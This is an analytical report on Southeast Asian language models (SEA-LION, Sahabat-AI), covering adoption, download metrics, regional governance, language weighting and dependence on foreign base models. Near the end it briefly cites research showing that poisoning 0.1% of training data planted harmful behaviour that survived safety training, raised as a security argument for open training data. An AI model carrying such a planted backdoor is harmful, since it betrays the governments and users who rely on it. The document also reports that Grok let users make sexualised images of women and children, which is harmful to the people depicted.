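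Indosat was investing in infrastructure. In August it launched Zankore, a data-centre venture that aims for one gigawatt of capacity, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026). In November, Lintasarta launched Deka LLM, a platform that gives companies access to a variety of models, according to Suheriadi (2026) in *Perkuat Kedaulatan Ekosistem AI Nasional, Lintasarta Hadirkan Deka LLM*. Investors have seen little return from these projects so far. Analysts expect AI to contribute materially to Indosat's profit in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest, according to Soenarso (2026) in *Masa Pembuktian Bisnis AI ISAT Diramal Baru Mulai 2027, Ini Indikator Kuncinya*.

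The Indonesian government has mostly given encouragement. Erick Thohir, then minister for state-owned enterprises, attended the 2024 launch. Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan, chairman of the National Economic Council, praised the companies in 2025 and called data sovereignty a matter of national independence. The state also owns 9.6% of Indosat, but Gordon describes the stake as left over from when the operator was a state enterprise, so it is not an investment in Sahabat-AI.

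The most concrete public-sector project is a chatbot that answers questions about identity cards and taxes. According to Gomes, Indosat and the Indian company Tech Mahindra were connecting it to a wider platform for citizens in November 2024, as part of a government AI initiative. Gomes does not say how many people use it. There is little sign of public money for the models themselves, or of ministries using them on a large scale, whereas Singapore's government pays for SEA-LION directly.

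### Uses in Singapore and Thailand

The clearest public-sector use of SEA-LION is at NHG Health, a group of public hospitals and clinics in Singapore, which needed a voice bot for patients. Its elderly callers mix English with Mandarin, switch into dialects and sometimes use Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. Kevin Kok, NHG Health's head of digital services, told a GovInsider event that leading models did not understand this speech well. His team fine-tuned SEA-LION for healthcare, which avoided the expense of developing its own model.

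Without SEA-LION, NHG Health could still have avoided training a model from scratch by fine-tuning Gemma or Llama, at a similar cost to fine-tuning SEA-LION. Using SEA-LION therefore saved it only the cost of the regional training, which is less than the cost of a whole model. It is also unclear how many calls the bot handles or how often it interprets them correctly.

In Thailand, UN Women chose SEA-LION for Talking Justice, a service designed to let migrant workers file complaints in their own languages from a phone or community centre. It combines translation with guidance towards legal or psychological help. A mistranslated complaint could harm the worker who made it. When Computer Weekly covered the project in November 2025, UN Women's consultant Cate Sumner still described it in the future tense. Commercial users include the technology services company NCS and Good Bards, which has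 added SEA-LION to its marketing software.

Thai researchers were among the first to adapt SEA-LION. In December 2023, weeks after the first release, *Southeast Asia LLMs* (Ong and Limkonchotiwat, 2023) presented WangchanLION, a version that Thai developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Limkonchotiwat was then a doctoral student at a Thai institute and later appears on the Sahabat-AI model card as a member of AI Singapore's team. Here, open release helped AI Singapore by bringing it into contact with people who could improve its models, a benefit that download figures don't measure.

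### Why downloads do not measure use

SEA-LION had about 235,000 downloads by May 2025, according to Malay Mail. The first Sahabat-AI models had more than 35,000 by June 2025, according to GoTo. Both figures are cumulative, but Hugging Face also shows a model's downloads over the past month. The figures below come from two snapshots about a year apart, GoTo's *Sahabat-AI* and GoTo's *Sahabat-AI V1*.

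| First Sahabat-AI models | Monthly downloads, about mid-2025 | Monthly downloads, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9B, fine-tuned | 4,580 | 275 |
| 9B, base | 196 | 28 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 1,300 | 261 |
| 8B, base | 86 | 12 |

The total fell by about 90%. Some decline is normal for models that are 18 months old, especially after a stronger one has come out, but the drop shows that the running total is a poor measure of current interest.

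Even the monthly download figures are a poor guide to use, because they can overstate or understate it. A developer may download a model, try it briefly and never open it again. A company's servers may download the same files each time they restart, which raises the count without adding a user. But GoTo needs only one copy to serve everyone who opens the chat service in GoPay, and the count doesn't include those people. It also leaves out people who get the model from another site, such as Ollama or Nvidia's catalogue.

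Active users, requests per day or calls resolved without human help would be much better measures. The number of further models also matters for Teo's argument that others will build on open models. Hugging Face lists two models fine-tuned from the 9B Sahabat-AI base, one of which is presumably GoTo's own.

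## Should Southeast Asia share one AI foundation?

Indonesian companies developed Sahabat-AI from SEA-LION, which AI Singapore had developed from one of Google's models. Teo would like more of the region to work this way. Others would prefer that Southeast Asian countries build a model together or each train their own.

### Public infrastructure, a joint model or national models

Teo describes SEA-LION as a combination of data, tests and a base model. "In the old days, governments built ports, railways and airports," he said at GovInsider's event in May 2026, and commercial activity then grew on top of them. He sees SEA-LION as the virtual equivalent. He supports spending public money on it because data and tests for the region's languages have been scarce. By his count, developers have 35 trillion tokens of English training text but less than one trillion in all Southeast Asian languages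 combined. For years they also judged their models with English tests because there were no others.

The 35-to-1 ratio is approximate. Six months earlier, AI Singapore had announced that it had shared more than a trillion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, which seems inconsistent with a total below one trillion. Token counts depend on the tokeniser and on whether repeated text is counted twice, so the two figures may have been counted differently.

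Teo hopes that users will help to maintain SEA-LION. His example is Linux, the free operating system that programmers and companies around the world maintain together. He said that one way to sustain SEA-LION was to find people who use it and "then contribute back to the community". He calls the model an artifact because it matters less to him than the skills around it. The Business Times summarises one of his essays as arguing that Singapore should put building at the centre of its AI strategy, because building is how capability forms.

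In *Building ASEAN's Voice in AI*, Satria Mahesya Muhammad (2025) calls SEA-LION a significant step but objects that its funding and technical development are centred in Singapore. Muhammad, a research assistant at the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) who wrote in a personal capacity, instead proposes a model "for ASEAN, by ASEAN", the association of Southeast Asian states. Members would form a consortium, pool staff and money in a research hub, and contribute text to an open language repository. Muhammad cites the precedent of Europe, where universities and companies typically jointly develop multilingual models with European Union funding. But the article names no European model and gives no results for one, so the comparison is an argument about fairness more than about quality.

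In Fulcrum, David Lam, a former visiting fellow at a Singaporean research institute, sets out the case for national models. His main example is Malaysia's ILMU, which the conglomerate YTL developed with Universiti Malaya and launched in August 2025. YTL trained ILMU from scratch, so it would be unaffected if Alibaba or Meta changed the terms of their models. A large team gathers licensed and Malaysian material, including educational and government texts, and all the training data stays in Malaysia. Lam writes that no other Southeast Asian country has taken this approach, but the first SEA-LION was also trained from scratch. Vietnam's AI law of December 2025 also emphasises sovereignty over data, infrastructure and models.

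A country can keep its data at home without training a model from scratch, because a ministry can fine-tune a downloaded model in its own data centre. By starting from scratch, YTL gains control over everything else the model learns from, but at a much higher cost. Lam also cites Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as a warning about foreign models. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok after it let users make sexualised images of women and children, and lifted the bans once xAI had restricted it. The three governments got the restrictions they wanted without having a replacement for Grok, so the episode is better evidence for regulation than for national models.

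Teo's own arguments give more support to those who favor national models. In a March 2026 interview, he warned that countries which rely entirely on AI from elsewhere have little influence over it, saying "if you're not at the table, you cannot say so" (The Star, *Singapore must train more people to build AI, top official says*). He was speaking of Singapore, but a Vietnamese official could say the same about SEA-LION. And if people gain skills by building AI, the country whose engineers build SEA-LION benefits more from it than the countries that download it. Singapore's government has never hidden that it wants this benefit. Tan called SEA-LION one of Singapore's two national models, and Teo spoke in 2024 of a strategic need for "sovereign capabilities", according to the Tech For Good Institute.

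### Who decides on languages and data

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's technical report on its September 2026 models, lists 41 contributors and acknowledges one funder, Singapore's National Research Foundation. Some contributors come from elsewhere in the region, but the report names no partner institution from another Southeast Asian country.

The team built v4.8 on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, with 30 and 120 billion parameters. For continued pre-training, it gave each collection of text a sampling weight, which sets how much that collection contributes to the mixture. The table shows the weights for some of the region's languages, along with SEA-HELM scores for the 30B model and the Nvidia model it started from.

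| Language | Weight, instruction data | Weight, translation pairs | Nemotron 3 Nano | SEA-LION v4.8 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 10 | 2 | 65.4 | 65.9 |
| Malay | 10 | 2 | 58.0 | 62.1 |
| Vietnamese | 10 | 2 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| Tamil | 10 | 2 | 22.5 | 33.1 |
| Burmese | 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Thai | – | 2 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| Filipino | – | – | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Khmer, Lao | – | 2 | – | – |
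| Javanese, Sundanese | – | 0.25 | – | – |

Tamil has the highest weight in the mixture, although Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country where it is an official language. Javanese has one of the lowest weights despite its many speakers, and Filipino has no text of its own. This doesn't prove that Singapore favours its own languages, because Burmese has the same weight as Tamil and Javanese text is scarce.

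The missing Filipino text may also have done little harm. The Filipino score rose by six points, while the score for Indonesian, which had a weight of 10, rose by half a point. AI Singapore attributes the Filipino gain to transfer from other languages, but it also used Filipino examples in later fine-tuning, so the cause is unclear. It lists the gap as a limitation and recommends filling it. Still, a team in Singapore could leave out the national language of a country of more than 110 million people without asking anyone there.

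AI Singapore also decides what the tests cover. The updated SEA-HELM it used for v4.8 covers seven languages but leaves out Javanese and Sundanese, which AI Singapore had added with GoTo.

### What users give back

People outside AI Singapore do contribute, mostly data and expertise. Mark Pereira told GovInsider that linguists and native speakers add to the data and check the models' answers. He also said that companies and governments help make "offspring models" for languages with little text. AI Singapore was also developing datasets with Indonesian, Malaysian and Vietnamese organisations, according to Computer Weekly. AI Singapore and Google have built Aquarium, a platform where anyone from researchers to grassroots groups can add or find datasets, Computer Weekly reported in 2025. Aquarium resembles the repository that Muhammad proposed, except that ASEAN does not own it.

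It is harder to tell how much outsiders have contributed, because the trillion tokens are what AI Singapore has shared with others. Its 2025 developer challenge attracted nearly 800 people in 235 teams. The winners built applications such as an offline server for rural schools in Indonesia and a pet insurance platform in Thailand. In Teo's comparison, these applications are commerce growing up around the port and do not help maintain it.

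The best-documented exchange took place within Singapore. *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) compared ways of teaching a model new languages. One was the usual method, continued pre-training on ordinary text, using AI Singapore's published collection. Another replaced that text with sentences paired with their English translations, and added some of the model's original kind of training text to prevent forgetting. With a small model and the same amount of training, the paired sentences gave a score of 24.1 for translation out of English, against 12.5 for ordinary text. Seven months later AI Singapore included translation pairs in the training of v4.8 and cited the paper. Public data had led to a finding that improved the public model, which is what Teo hopes for.

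Builders of national models can contribute too. SEA-HELM now includes Thai Exam, a test from the developers of Typhoon, a separate family of Thai models. But no other government in the region appears among SEA-LION's funders.

The comparison with Linux fits data and tests much better than it fits models. A programmer can send the Linux maintainers a correction of a few lines, which they can read and add, and later versions will keep it. Linux's licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to make its source code available, while the MIT licence AI Singapore uses for its own work does not. Even adopters who want to contribute an improved model have trouble doing so. When GoTo trained SEA-LION on Javanese, it changed billions of parameters in a model with Gemma's structure. AI Singapore cannot simply copy those changes into a model built on Qwen or Nemotron, but it could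 train any of these models on GoTo's Javanese text.

### Leaving with a copy

Unlike a port, SEA-LION can be copied. If a Philippine agency disliked the plans for the next version, or Singapore stopped funding the project, the agency could keep running its downloaded copy as long as it followed the licence. AI Singapore also publishes the base versions of v4.8, so the agency could add Filipino text and continue the pre-training itself without asking anyone's permission.

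Downloading the model would give the agency no say in AI Singapore's choice of base model, text mixture or release date for the next version, and AI Singapore would keep any data it had not published. The agency's copy would fall behind as other developers released better models. To keep up, the agency would need its own engineers, the local capability that Teo tells every country to develop.

AI Singapore needs users to justify its funding, so the adopters that could most easily leave have the most influence. GoTo now releases models under its own name and could probably manage alone, which gives it more influence than a university in Laos that probably could not.

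A formal vote would require a joint institution, though not necessarily a treaty. Lam points to Latam-GPT, which 60 institutions in 15 Latin American countries are developing without formal governance between states. The speed of releases is a bigger obstacle. AI Singapore released v4.5 in May 2026 and v4.8, on a different base model, four months later. ASEAN decides by consensus and would struggle to approve base models at that rate. Countries could more easily share decisions about languages and tests, which change more slowly.

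Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has described a similar division for data. In June 2026 she said that every country built its own airports, but that they are useful only because governments agreed on rules that let aircraft fly between them. Her comparison fits national models with common tests and data formats at least as well as it fits a single regional model. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 and that its plans include shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders. AI Singapore's *1st AI Ready ASEAN National Policy Roundtable Report* (2026) urges Singapore to keep investing in foundational models to widen access across the region. Wider access would help SEA-LION's users, but it would not address Muhammad's objection, which is about control.

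### Foreign base models and the freedom to switch

Much of each SEA-LION version comes from abroad, which weakens any claim that it makes the region independent. For v4.8, Nvidia supplied the starting model and the tokeniser. An Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters served as the teacher in the later training, and AI Singapore then merged the results with Nvidia's models. According to Google DeepMind, AI Singapore trained the Gemma edition of v4 on Google's cloud. TechNode reported that for the Qwen edition, Alibaba Cloud gave technical support while AI Singapore supplied regional datasets and ran the evaluation.

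AI Singapore can change base models much more freely between versions. It has used models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Nvidia and a Swiss team, and in May 2026 it released a Chinese-based and an American-based model on the same day, as Montalan announced. Switching also costs little. Continued pre-training and fine-tuning of v4.8's larger model, the 120B, took roughly 8,700 GPU hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Nguyen and colleagues put the cost of their own 1,440 hours on the same type of chip at just under US$12,000. At that rate, the computing for the 120B model would cost about US$72,000, not counting salaries and failed runs.

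So a supplier that withdrew its models would delay AI Singapore but probably not stop it. The low price also weakens the case for sharing one model, because most governments in the region could afford to adapt Nemotron or Qwen themselves. They would find it harder to reproduce years of collecting text, writing tests and training staff.

In *Panel Discussion Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Economic Summit* (2026), Josephine Teo makes the general case for this approach. She argues that very few countries can build and own every part of an AI system, so sovereignty should include the autonomy to make "smart choices". In her view, buyers should judge a product on performance, cost, security and resilience, and care less about whether it comes from "country A or country B". They should also avoid relying too heavily on one supplier and know what they would do if a service disappeared.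 AsiaOne (2026) put the argument in its headline, *Choose value over origin*.

SEA-LION does well by the standard of being able to switch. Security is harder, because Josephine Teo also wants buyers to know how a product was built, but Google and Alibaba keep the training text of Gemma and Qwen secret. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's training data caused harmful behaviour that survived later safety training. They consider models with undisclosed data risky for government use.

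Their alternative, OpenSeal, starts from OLMo 2, an American model whose training data is public. They report that it performs at least as well as existing Southeast Asian models on translation and commonsense reasoning. The evidence is narrow, since they trained OpenSeal on translations, and in their trials with the small model the new method improved reasoning scores by less than a point. Public data does not guarantee safety either. OLMo 2 learned from about four trillion tokens, and finding and checking even 0.1% of that would mean going through four billion. But outside researchers can at least search OLMo 2's training data, which they cannot do with Gemma's or Qwen's.

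A base model that works well for the region overall can also work poorly for some of its languages. Nemotron's tokeniser splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser did. A Cambodian business would therefore need several times as much computation to process the same Khmer document. AI Singapore acknowledges that more training data cannot fully make up for this. The published scores show how well v4.8 handles Tamil, but the updated SEA-HELM does not cover Khmer or Lao.
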